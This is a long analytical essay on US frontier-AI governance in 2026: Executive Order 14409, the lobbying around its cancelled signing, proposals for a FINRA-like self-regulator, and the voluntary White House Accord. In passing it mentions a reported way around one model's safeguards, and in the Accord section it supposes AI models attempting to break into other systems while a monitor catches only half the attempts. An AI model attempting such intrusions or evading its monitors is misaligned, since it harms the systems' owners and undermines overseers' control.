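Agencies sometimes delay rules on purpose. Rachel Augustine Potter, a political scientist, argues in *Bending the Rules* (2019) that agencies hurry when the president, Congress and the courts look friendly, and "slow-roll" a rule when one of them looks hostile. An official who expects a better reception next year has a reason to ask for one more round of analysis. Her evidence comes from patterns across thousands of rules, so it can't show whether a particular delay was deliberate, and officials rarely admit when one was.

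### Which causes apply to executive orders

An executive order avoids the comment period, the cost-benefit analysis and OIRA's regulatory review. At Copeland's earlier average of 51 days per review, OIRA would take 102 days to review a proposed rule and a final rule. The usual 60 days for comments would bring the total to 162 days, almost three times as long as the White House took to produce Executive Order 14409. That total excludes the time needed to draft the rule and answer comments.

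The other causes of delay still apply to executive orders. Frontier models are as complicated a subject for an order as for a regulation, officials get pulled onto other work, offices disagree, and a president can worry about the politics. Deliberately stalling an order may even be easier than stalling a regulation, because nobody publishes a list of draft orders under review, so an official can hold one up without anyone outside noticing.

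But the president can end a dispute over an order in an afternoon, so his attention is the main limit on speed. In May 2026 he turned to the text late, disliked parts of it, and reversed a decision his staff thought they had made. If they had brought him the disputed points in April, they might have saved the 12 days, although he could still have changed his mind.

Implementation brings back much of the ordinary bureaucracy. The framework needed the agreement of several agencies and, in practice, the companies. 高 reports that in August the White House still hadn't put any one department or official in charge of AI oversight, and that Cairncross, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Lutnick were leading it together. A developer with an urgent question about its model might need an answer from all three.

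### The costs of waiting and of hurrying

The best argument for speed is that models change faster than rules. In the 116 days between the announcement of Mythos and the framework's deadline, Anthropic released Fable 5, OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 series, and Moonshot released Kimi K3. A regulation begun the day Mythos was announced would come out in the spring of 2030 if it took the average time GAO found for rulemaking.

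Companies still faced government restrictions during the delay. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed a voluntary order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Coleman, Amazon had reportedly told officials how a user could get around Fable's safeguards. The controls restricted use by foreigners, but Anthropic had to switch both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. Fable came back on 1 July with stronger filters. At the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners before releasing it to the public on 9 July.

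Both companies were unhappy with what they saw as an inconsistent approach and hoped the framework would fix it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*. Delay can hurt even a company that wants light rules, because officials who are worried about a model may not wait for the framework before they act.

The same events are also the best argument against haste. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the Fable ban "chaotic" and said it might preview how the administration would regulate AI. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) describes a behind-the-scenes scramble that some experts thought the government could have avoided. Commerce may have been right that the safeguards were too weak, but a decision that affected every customer of a model deserved more preparation than officials seem to have given it.

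Critics of haste also say that quick rules don't last, but Biden's order and its reporting proposal suggest that slow ones may not either. Commerce published the proposal 317 days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, and it still had no final rule when Trump revoked the order 448 days after the signing. If Commerce had finished in time, the new administration would have had to formally repeal the rule. Because it hadn't, the administration could simply drop the proposal, so anyone in government who opposed the reporting duty only had to wait.

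Officials can use extra time to strengthen a rule, for example by gathering evidence, hearing from people outside the largest companies, or turning an order into a regulation. But longer drafting alone does not make an order harder to revoke. The 12 extra days in May and June 2026 mostly gave the companies a shorter window. The White House never asked for public comments, which might have exposed the missing criteria for trusted partners or the awkward dates in CISA's task.

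Some tasks are also more urgent than others. CISA could tell agencies to patch their computers within days because it had the power and knowledge to do so, and an older directive to build on. Deciding which models the government should see before anyone else is harder, and mistakes could favour some companies over others. The administration could still have put a first version of the framework into use in August, published everything except the test itself, and revised the framework after comments. Commerce put the 2025 export rule into effect before considering comments, but only days before a change of president. If it had started the same process a year earlier, companies would have been complying with the rule for months before anyone could drop it.

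## How companies influence a draft

A company that wants to change a proposed regulation can write to the agency, and anyone can read the letter. Lobbying on an executive order happens in private, and the people who described the lobbying on Executive Order 14409 to reporters gave conflicting accounts.

### Channels and the records they leave

| Channel | When companies can use it | What the public can find out |
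|---|---|---|
| Public comments | After an agency publishes a proposed regulation | Who commented, when and usually what they wrote, plus the agency's response |
| Meetings at OIRA | While OIRA reviews a regulation | The date, subject and participants, and any documents they handed over, but not what they said |
| Consultation on an unpublished draft | Any time before the final text | Nothing, unless someone leaks it |
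| Calls to the president | Any time | Nothing at first, and possibly White House records years later |

Comments are the best evidence of a company's influence, because a researcher can compare what the company asked for with what the agency changed. OIRA's log shows that a company tried to influence the draft, but often doesn't show what the company wanted.

Companies that employ lobbyists must also report every quarter how much they spent, which subjects they lobbied on and which agencies they lobbied. Anthropic's first-quarter lobbying spending rose from $360,000 in 2025 to $1.6 million in 2026, according to *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026). Companies don't have to disclose what position they took, and a chief executive who makes a few calls generally doesn't count as a lobbyist.

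Under the Presidential Records Act, the White House has to preserve records of the president's official business, but the public can't request them until five years after he leaves office. For Trump that means January 2034 at the earliest, and he can keep some kinds of records closed for longer.

### The signing Trump called off

The officials who drafted the order thought they had the industry's consent. *Silicon override* (2026), a Washington Post report reprinted in the Mumbai Mirror, describes weeks of discussion with "extensive input from tech industry leaders". Cai, Haslett and Wendler reported in Politico (*Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, 2026) that industry officials received a summary of the order on Tuesday 19 May.

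David Sacks had also seen the draft order. He had left his post as AI czar in March but, as Görgen notes, still co-chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers. The Post reported that Michael Kratsios, Sean Cairncross and Will Scharf, the White House staff secretary, briefed Sacks that week. He told them he could accept the order, though he wanted a shorter window.

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that on Wednesday the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony the next afternoon. A senior White House official told Politico that Sacks began raising concerns that night, including that a voluntary system might one day become mandatory. On Thursday morning he called Trump "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included". The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before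 it was due to start, when some executives were already on planes.

Sacks reportedly told Trump that companies were already cooperating and that government reviews would slow them down and help China. He also said the order could hold up small updates to existing models. White House officials replied that 90 days was only a maximum and that minor updates wouldn't have to wait. They were right about the maximum, but whether minor updates had to wait would have depended on the NSA, since an update to a covered model would presumably pass the threshold too.

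In public, Trump cited only his dislike of parts of the text and the race with China, and didn't mention any calls.

Reporters disagree about who else spoke to him and when. Semafor credits Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks together, and adds that they appealed to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Musk and Meta both denied having swayed the decision, as AFP reported in Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*

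| Account | Sacks | Musk and Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, by Cai and colleagues | Called Trump on Thursday morning, before the cancellation | Not named, though one source mentions opposition from other industry leaders |
| Washington Post, in *Silicon override* | Spoke with Trump before the cancellation | Their calls helped persuade Trump, but one source puts them on Thursday afternoon, after he had announced it |
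| Axios | Spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning | Both spoke with Trump in the same period |
| Musk's denial | Not mentioned | Musk spoke with Trump only after Trump had declined to sign, and didn't know what the order contained |
| Meta's denial | Not mentioned | Zuckerberg spoke with Trump only after the cancellation |

### Who changed the outcome

The evidence about Sacks is strong. All three news organisations report that he spoke with Trump before the cancellation, and Politico's sources include a senior White House official. Officials embarrassed by the reversal had a reason to blame an outsider, but Sacks did not respond to Politico's request for comment, and none of these reports includes a denial from him.

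The evidence that Musk and Zuckerberg stopped the order is much weaker. Both had an interest in denying it, but one of the Post's sources gives the same timing for their calls as they do. Axios gives a different timing but doesn't describe the calls. If the calls came in the afternoon, they couldn't have caused the cancellation. They may still have made Trump firmer about it, because the Post's source says he told his staff afterward that the order could not move forward. If so, that effect lasted less than two weeks.

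Even in Sacks's case, nobody can say what Trump would have done without the call. Axios' source said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, he might have backed out anyway, or another adviser might have talked him out of it.

Four people also told Politico that Trump delayed the signing partly because several chief executives couldn't come at short notice. The White House had invited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, according to The Daily Record's *Trump delays executive order on AI oversight hours before planned signing* (2026), but Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all expected to send more junior people. Attendance can't be the whole explanation, because Trump could have rescheduled the ceremony without changing the text.

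Industry opponents of the order also didn't get what they reportedly wanted. WIRED reports that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles worked with Bessent and Cairncross to revive the order. Trump signed it on 2 June with a shorter window. Sacks then praised the order for expressly forbidding a new licensing system (NewsBusters, *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, 2026), although the draft he had helped to stop contained the same ban.

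Frazier and Rozenshtein think the lack of a reliable process for settling such disagreements is a deeper problem that hurts even the people who celebrated the cancellation.

That same week, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters also sought changes, urging him in an open letter to require testing of powerful models before release. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, cites a poll of Republican voters in which 79% favoured government testing before release. The Future of Life Institute, which ran the poll, campaigns for such testing, which is a reason for some caution about the figure. The order didn't include the letter's main demand, whereas a phone call was enough to stop a signing.

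### What studies of lobbying have found

Researchers know more about lobbying on regulations, because comments and OIRA's logs let them study many rules at once. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Yackee and Yackee examined more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments from 1994 to 2001. They recorded whether commenters wanted more or less regulation, then checked whether each final rule regulated more or less than its proposal. Agencies tended to change rules in the direction business commenters wanted, and more so when businesses made up a larger share of commenters. The study found no such effect for other groups.

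Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee studied lobbying at OMB in *Influence and the Administrative Process* (2015), using about 1,500 rules that OMB had reviewed. Rules were more likely to change during review when outside groups had lobbied on them. This was also true when only businesses had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had.

Both studies suggest that businesses benefit more from these channels than other groups do. They are weaker evidence about executive orders on frontier models, where a few companies deal directly with the White House and hold most of the technical knowledge.

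Lobbying doesn't necessarily cause the changes that follow it. In a hypothetical set of 100 controversial rules and 100 routine ones, reviewers ignore lobbyists and change 80% of the controversial rules and 40% of the routine ones. Companies lobby on 50 of the controversial rules and 10 of the routine ones. Reviewers would then change, on average, about 73% of the lobbied rules and 54% of the others, only because companies lobbied more on controversial rules.

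| | Controversial rules changed | Routine rules changed | Total changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies lobbied | 40 of 50 | 4 of 10 | 44 of 60 (73%) |
| Companies didn't lobby | 40 of 50 | 36 of 90 | 76 of 140 (54%) |

Rules that companies lobbied on change more often, even though lobbying has no effect here. Companies pay more attention to rules that were likely to change anyway. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing rules of similar cost or importance, but they can't measure everything that makes a rule controversial.

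It is hard to tell how much companies influenced a single order, because there is no other order to compare it with. Industry officials pushed to cut the access window from 90 days to 14, according to three of Politico's sources, and the signed order has 30. The companies probably had some effect, but the drafters may have started at 90 expecting to come down. An agency short of testers might also have wanted a shorter window even if no company had asked for one. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, as saying that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if every review took the full time, the government would have about six models under review at once with a 90-day window, two with a 30-day window, and one with a 14-day window.

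Companies may also have influenced the draft in ways that a comparison of the two known texts would miss. They gave input for weeks before the draft leaked, so they may have won their biggest concessions in earlier versions that nobody outside the process has seen.

### A divided industry

AI companies were not united against the order, despite reports of "industry concerns" in May. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured it, according to Kahn. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, had told reporters the week before that the company believed in working with the government on safety. Axios found tech companies "broadly supportive" of testing.

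A company could support the order and still ask for 14 days, so those who wanted a shorter window didn't necessarily want Trump to cancel. Sacks sought both within a few days. Companies may also have disagreed about who should do the testing. One of Politico's sources said industry officials wanted the intelligence agencies to lead, whereas Gold found that much of the industry preferred CAISI. They could both be right if they had talked to different companies.

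In June, three developers published proposals for federal rules that went beyond the order. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, describes some of their features:

- Anthropic would decide which developers to cover by using a combination of financial measures of the company, rather than the computation used to train a model. Amodei also wrote that Trump's order should go further and require tests for cyber and biological risks, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).
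- OpenAI wanted to build on CAISI's expertise.
- Google proposed an industry body under government supervision, modelled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers. Its rules would also apply to foreign models, and countries would eventually accept each other's tests.

These proposals would give the government more power than the order does, but they differ on who would hold it. Each company also suggested an arrangement it could probably accept. OpenAI already had a testing agreement with CAISI, and an industry body would let large developers like Google help write the rules.

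### Amodei's outline for a federal law

On 30 November 2026, Amodei went further in an essay on legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues for slowing down. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what the law would contain:

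- Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, and could also stop a company from training a model or using it internally.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
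- A much more capable model would have to wait before its developer could use it to improve future models. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, gives the period as 60 to 90 days.
- Limits would apply to how fast capabilities advance across the industry. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report, explains that the government could block training or use of a model whose capabilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

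Unlike Executive Order 14409, Amodei's proposed law would apply from the start of training, cover more than cyber skills and give the government a veto. States could still pass stricter laws, and companies that followed the federal rules could still be sued for harm.

Anthropic has started doing some of this voluntarily. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also plans to wait 14 days before using a new model in research on future ones, at most a quarter of the wait Amodei wants in law. A reasonable explanation for the gap is that a company that waits 60 days alone falls 60 days behind its rivals, while a law would hold everyone back equally. But a 14-day wait also delays Anthropic fairly little, so it isn't strong evidence that the company would welcome the longer wait.

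Critics objected to the outline for different reasons. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, thought the waiting periods were too short to stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argued that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so companies might carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Representative Greg Casar wants to ban superintelligent AI altogether.

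### Why companies ask for rules

Amodei says his reason is public safety. He argues that voluntary promises can't be enough, because one company that breaks them can put everyone at risk. Concern for safety would explain why Anthropic kept Mythos from the public and delayed its next model at its own expense. Sacks could be equally sincere in believing that reviews would help China win.

But a company risks little by asking for a strict law that is unlikely to pass. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and Steven Cohen, a Columbia University professor, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation. A company's response to actual bills is therefore better evidence of what it wants. Common Dreams quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI as saying that Anthropic has supported exactly one federal bill. That bill, an industry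 draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if the model threatened imminent catastrophe. If Bullock is right, Anthropic backed a bill that conflicts with at least two points in the essay its chief executive published weeks later.

Sacks describes Anthropic's position as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to serve themselves. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a strategy "based on fear-mongering", as Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts with approval. An economic argument for his view is that fixed testing costs weigh more heavily on cheaper models. A testing programme costing $20 million per model would add 1% to the cost of a $2 billion model but 20% to the cost of a $100 million one. Thomas points out that established companies have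 an interest in deciding which firms a rule covers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when it called for a slower pace.

However, a rule that covers only the most capable models mostly burdens the leading companies. If self-interest explained everything, companies that were behind should have welcomed the May order, because it would have delayed Anthropic and OpenAI more than them. Görgen instead suggests that Musk's AI company stood to gain from the order's collapse. Musk later responded favourably to Amodei's September essay on slowing down, as the head of a company trying to catch up might well do. The self-interest theory can explain both support for a rule and opposition to it, so it isn't much help in identifying motives. It is more useful for examining particular clauses, such as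 those that define a frontier developer or set out who pays for the tests.

Companies may also support a mild rule because they fear a harsher one. This fits the trade association for computer and communications companies, whose head wants one national standard instead of many different state laws (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The explanation fits Anthropic less well. Amodei had already called for mandatory testing by 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, so those restrictions can't have prompted him. He was also asking for it months before the Democrats won Congress, though their victory may explain why he published a detailed outline in November. And a company that mainly feared state laws would want federal law to override them. Amodei opposes that in his outline, though the October bill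 would partly have done it.

The same fear can lead a company to oppose a mild rule if it expects a later president to expand it. Sacks made that argument to Trump in May.

Bullock suggests learning more about Anthropic's motives by writing the bill that Amodei's essay describes and asking whether the company supports it. Anthropic's lobbying reports would then show whether the company had lobbied on the bill, but not whether it was for or against it.

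## Voluntary, self-regulatory and mandatory rules

David Sacks warned Trump in May 2026 that a voluntary review of AI models might one day become mandatory. That would take more than a president's decision, because the government needs more legal authority to compel a company than to ask for its help. That summer, Google and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent each backed a version of a middle option, an industry body that would regulate its own members under a federal agency's supervision.

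### What each kind of rule requires in law

A voluntary rule requires only the company's consent. Officials don't need a statute to ask a developer for early access to a model, and the developer can refuse or stop cooperating later. The main legal risk falls on the companies, because competitors who agree on common standards may break antitrust law.

A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members under government supervision. Its rules bind even members who voted against them, so Congress has to pass a statute that requires companies to join and puts an agency in charge of supervising the body. The Constitution also limits how much power Congress can give a private group, a principle known as the private nondelegation doctrine. Under this doctrine, the body's rules can't take effect until the government approves them, and Thomas notes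 that some courts also want the supervising agency to be able to edit them. In 2022, a federal appeals court ruled against the national horse-racing authority because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) couldn't change the authority's rules. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks.

An agency can impose a mandatory rule only if a statute covers the particular duty. The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from AI developers, and export-control law lets the Commerce Department restrict foreign access to a model. Neither clearly allows an agency to make every frontier developer pass a safety test before releasing a model in the United States.

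The government can also give developers a financial reason to follow a voluntary rule. If agencies buy AI only from developers that submit to testing, a developer can still refuse, but it loses its federal customers.

### The argument that voluntary rules harden

Accounts of Sacks's call to Trump give his conclusion without much of the reasoning. In Frazier and Rozenshtein's version, the worry was that voluntary review could turn into licensing in practice. The argument seems to need three premises:

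1. A voluntary review creates tests, staff and procedures that didn't exist before.
2. Once most companies take part, refusing becomes costly.
3. A later government can then compel what has already become routine.

Executive Order 14409 created new mechanisms, including a classified benchmark and a clearinghouse for software flaws. The law firm Ropes & Gray thinks these could become "de facto compliance expectations". But agencies can also lose capacity, as CISA's staff cuts showed, and a benchmark goes out of date quickly if nobody has the money to update it.

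Refusing voluntary testing could expose a developer to liability for negligence, because courts consider whether a company took the care that a reasonable company would have taken. Suppose five of the six leading developers let officials test their models, the sixth refuses, and criminals use the sixth company's model to shut down a hospital. The hospital's lawyers would ask why the company skipped a check that all its rivals accepted. Ropes & Gray expects popular voluntary frameworks to become standards of care in this way, and also warns of informal pressure on companies that stay out. It cites California, where a certification scheme for companies that sell AI to the state may influence what other customers expect.

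Developers have already seen the federal government apply pressure. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days after Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June. A developer that saw this might well volunteer for a review. But Commerce used an old export law, before the voluntary framework existed, so the episode is poor evidence that voluntary review causes such pressure.

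Voluntary testing by companies doesn't give an agency legal authority to require it, but it can make a mandate easier to adopt politically. Regulators measure a rule's cost against what companies would do without the rule. Suppose testing costs $20 million per model and six developers each release one model a year. A mandate would add $120 million a year if none of them already tested, but only $20 million if five did. Those five would also have a reason to support the mandate, because it would remove the sixth company's cost advantage.

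Seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023, and the White House (2023) announced that September that eight more had joined. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. Forty-eight days after that announcement, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report their test results. The White House (2024) later wrote that the order "built on" the voluntary commitments.

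This looks a lot like what Sacks feared, but Biden's officials were still collecting commitments when they said they were developing an order, so the commitments may have been a stopgap until they could issue a rule they already wanted. The order also made only some of the commitments mandatory, since it required developers to report test results but not to have outside experts do the testing. Trump revoked the order before Commerce had finished the regulation. His administration's own demand for incident reports in October 2026 is a newer test of the argument.

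### The licensing ban and the alternative to a settled process

Frazier and Rozenshtein believe the drafters of Executive Order 14409 wrote its licensing ban, clause 3(c), to answer Sacks's objection. The ban is only a partial answer because a later president can remove it and it doesn't change what a company risks by refusing to cooperate. Even without a licensing requirement, a court could treat testing as a reasonable precaution, and an official could telephone a company and ask it to delay a release. By October, Conner was calling the framework a "de facto" licensing system despite the ban, but one commentator's label doesn't establish that officials have blocked a release under it.

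Frazier and Rozenshtein reply more convincingly that the government will seek access to dangerous models whether or not it has a settled process. Without one, they argue, it will get access through back channels, on terms that change from case to case. They quote Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who called this alternative "opaque and essentially lawless". They also expected the White House to overreach if it came under pressure after a serious AI-enabled cyberattack.

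They published this on 26 May. Commerce restricted Anthropic's models 17 days later, without waiting for a serious attack. Trump had signed the order by then, but agencies hadn't finished the framework. The episode supports the prediction that officials would improvise, but it can't show that a working framework would have stopped them. The order left Commerce's export powers intact, so the department could restrict models this way again.

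Sacks's argument is strongest if the government would otherwise leave companies alone, and the events of June suggest that it wouldn't. He could reply that improvised restrictions end when officials calm down, while a framework stays and grows. Commerce did lift its restrictions within weeks. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a voluntary programme can become the template for a mandatory one, but think the cyber threat justifies the risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the signed order, according to Fortune, so the largest developers apparently considered the risk acceptable too.

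### How FINRA gets its power

The June restrictions made a more permanent arrangement attractive to both companies and officials. The model they kept returning to was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private non-profit body, but it can fine a broker or end the broker's career. Its power comes from federal law and from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC):

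1. Federal law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to join a registered association, which in practice means FINRA.
2. FINRA drafts a rule and files it with the SEC.
3. The SEC publishes the rule for comment, then approves or rejects it.
4. FINRA inspects its members and punishes those that break the rules.
5. A member can appeal to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

The SEC can also, in the statute's words, "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules. Thomas says it rarely uses this power. But the power still gives FINRA a reason to write rules the SEC will accept. Brokers comply because a firm that FINRA expels loses most of its business. A self-regulatory body for AI would need to be able to threaten its members with an equally severe penalty.

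### Who would control an AI version

Thomas proposed a self-regulatory organisation for AI in April 2026. In June, Google proposed a FINRA-style body that it called a "FARO". In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a similar plan under his own name and said he wanted the body operating before the end of the year. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Bessent had helped develop another version, and that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. Claims Journal reprinted the report as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*.

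| Proposal | Who would set standards or review models | Government supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Google | An industry body on the FINRA model | Federal government |
| Hassabis | A board of independent technical experts | Federal government, with agencies and national laboratories helping to design tests |
| Bessent, as reported | An independent regulator, with AI and financial companies helping to set standards | SEC |
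| Thomas | Technical staff under a board with an independent majority | A new Commerce agency built from part of CAISI |

Hassabis would give most control to experts and have the industry pay for the staff and computing they need. Bessent's plan would give banks a say, which fits his concern about cyberattacks on the financial system. According to Claims Journal, the plan was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about such attacks and AI companies tired of inconsistent treatment. Officials hadn't settled how to fund the body, what tests it would require or exactly what the SEC would do.

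Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk praised Hassabis's plan. Rivals can agree on a plan like this more easily before anyone has named the board or chosen the tests.

The SEC is an odd choice of supervisor because, as Thomas points out, it lacks the technical staff and secure facilities to evaluate a model for cyber or biological threats, although it has more experience than any other agency at overseeing self-regulatory bodies. He prefers CAISI's experts, and would move the part of CAISI that tests models out of NIST, which isn't a regulator, and leave jobs such as assessing foreign models there.

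Thomas also argues that formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer one agency over another. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. He couldn't remove the board of a self-regulatory organisation set up as a private non-profit, so the organisation might be more independent than the agency supervising it. This is an advantage, but the president would still control the agency that approves the organisation's rules and budget. Thomas would let that agency edit the rules only on certain subjects, require it to give reasons and let courts review disputes.

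Another argument for an industry body is that it could pay high salaries and charge the industry for them. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, far above ordinary government salaries. Thirty of them would cost $30 million, more than twice the annual funding Gold reported for CAISI. Thomas accepts that in principle Congress could let an ordinary regulator do the same, but says it has never given a direct regulator both powers, whereas it has repeatedly set up self-regulatory organisations.

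### The stalled draft order

By late August, the administration had turned the idea into a draft executive order and circulated it internally. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the order had stalled. Two people who had seen a draft told the publication that it called for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that make state-of-the-art models.

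Several problems already visible in July could explain the delay. The funding and the SEC's role were unsettled, and Trump hadn't yet reviewed the plan. Sacks was also unhappy with the direction of policy. After Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 that month, he complained that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. He had helped stop one order in May. These explanations are inferences, and the cause may have been something else.

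An executive order can't force developers to join a private body, make that body's rules binding on them or exempt them from antitrust law, so the law would have been an obstacle even if everyone in the White House had agreed. The SEC's power over FINRA comes from securities statutes, so an order directing the SEC to supervise AI safety tests would have little legal basis.

Thomas thinks a president could still build a weaker version without Congress. The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, used this power in 2020 to let medical equipment suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. AI developers could form a body under a similar agreement, write testing guidelines and submit them to CAISI for approval. Agencies could then refuse to buy AI from companies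 that didn't follow the guidelines.

Such a body would be organised like FINRA but could not compel compliance as FINRA can with brokers. It would have some influence over companies that want government contracts, but much less over a developer that sells mainly to consumers. Any member could leave, and a later president could end the arrangement.

### Capture and competition

The obvious objection is that the companies would write weak rules for themselves. Thomas has several replies:

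- Independent governors would outnumber industry ones by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.
- If the body failed to produce an adequate rule by a deadline, the supervising agency could write its own.
- Rivals would want each other inspected, because each rule costs some companies more than others.
- Companies would name safety officers, who might need a licence from the body to sign off on tests. An officer who could lose that licence would have a personal reason to resist pressure from an employer.

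The agency's threat to step in is the most convincing of these, provided the agency has enough expertise to carry it out. The independent majority is weaker than it sounds, because on a board like FINRA's, the 10 industry governors would need to persuade only two others to win a vote. Thomas would also require a majority of the industry governors to support each new independent governor. He wants people whom companies respect, but this would let companies veto the people meant to restrain them.

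Rivalry may also work less well in AI than he hopes. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, while only a handful of companies develop frontier models. A developer that demands a tough inspection of a competitor can expect the same demand in return, so both may prefer to keep quiet.

Another objection is that established companies would use the rules to keep out new ones. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Thomas tries to prevent this by having the supervising agency, not the body, decide which developers must join. The agency would also write the rules for open-weight models, so that developers of closed models couldn't write them for their competitors. He would start with developers of models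 trained with at least 10^26 operations. At that scale, he argues, the cost of taking part is tiny compared with the cost of computing.

That answer works well for companies that train very large models, but less well for small ones. Thomas would fund the body with a charge on companies that provide computing power, which would pass it on to all their customers. A start-up below the threshold would therefore help pay for a body in which it had no vote. The charge might be small, but Thomas leaves the percentage to Congress.

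### The four layers of the Accord

About a month after the report of the stalled order, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here means AI in general. The Accord keeps the idea that companies should meet to set standards, but leaves out the supervising agency, the compulsory membership and the penalties. Microsoft's Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

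Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes much of the text. It asks each company for four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
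3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The arrangement resembles financial auditing, but financial auditors apply detailed accounting standards. Under the Accord, auditors check only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". Suppose a company designs a monitor to catch half of its models' attempts to break into other systems. If an auditor confirmed that the monitor catches half, the company would pass despite the attempts it misses.

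The voluntary AI safety accord doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls", as AI governance researcher Luiza Jarovsky points out in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. It also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) reports that Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that companies get to define safety for themselves. The companies have promised to write common standards, which could fill some of these gaps. California has also passed laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring, and the companies could use that process to choose theirs.

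The 2023 commitments were stricter about testing, because companies promised to have outsiders test their AI systems before release. An auditor could meet the Accord's terms by examining the company's controls without testing the model. The Accord is stricter about management, since it involves the board and a separate internal team.

AI Central's newsletter article *Incumbent Advantage* argues that all the leading developers already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If so, the Accord mostly describes their existing practices. The article suggests they signed because of a line that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later. If that happened, the leading developers would have written a law they already complied with, while smaller developers would have to build these safeguards from scratch.

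If Congress turned the Accord into law, the effect on small companies would depend on the wording. The Accord refers to companies "training and deploying" frontier models, and Crowell & Moring note that far more companies deploy models than train them. A law with the same wording could cover a business that only uses someone else's model, while a law limited to the largest developers would do little harm to small companies. Congress is already considering the FRONTIER Act, which shares many of the Accord's principles, so the exact wording may soon matter.

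### What "morally binding" adds in law

Trump's phrase "morally binding" has no legal effect. The Accord doesn't rest on a statute, sets no penalty for breaking it and appears to give the companies nothing specific in return for their promises, so a court would probably not treat it as a contract.

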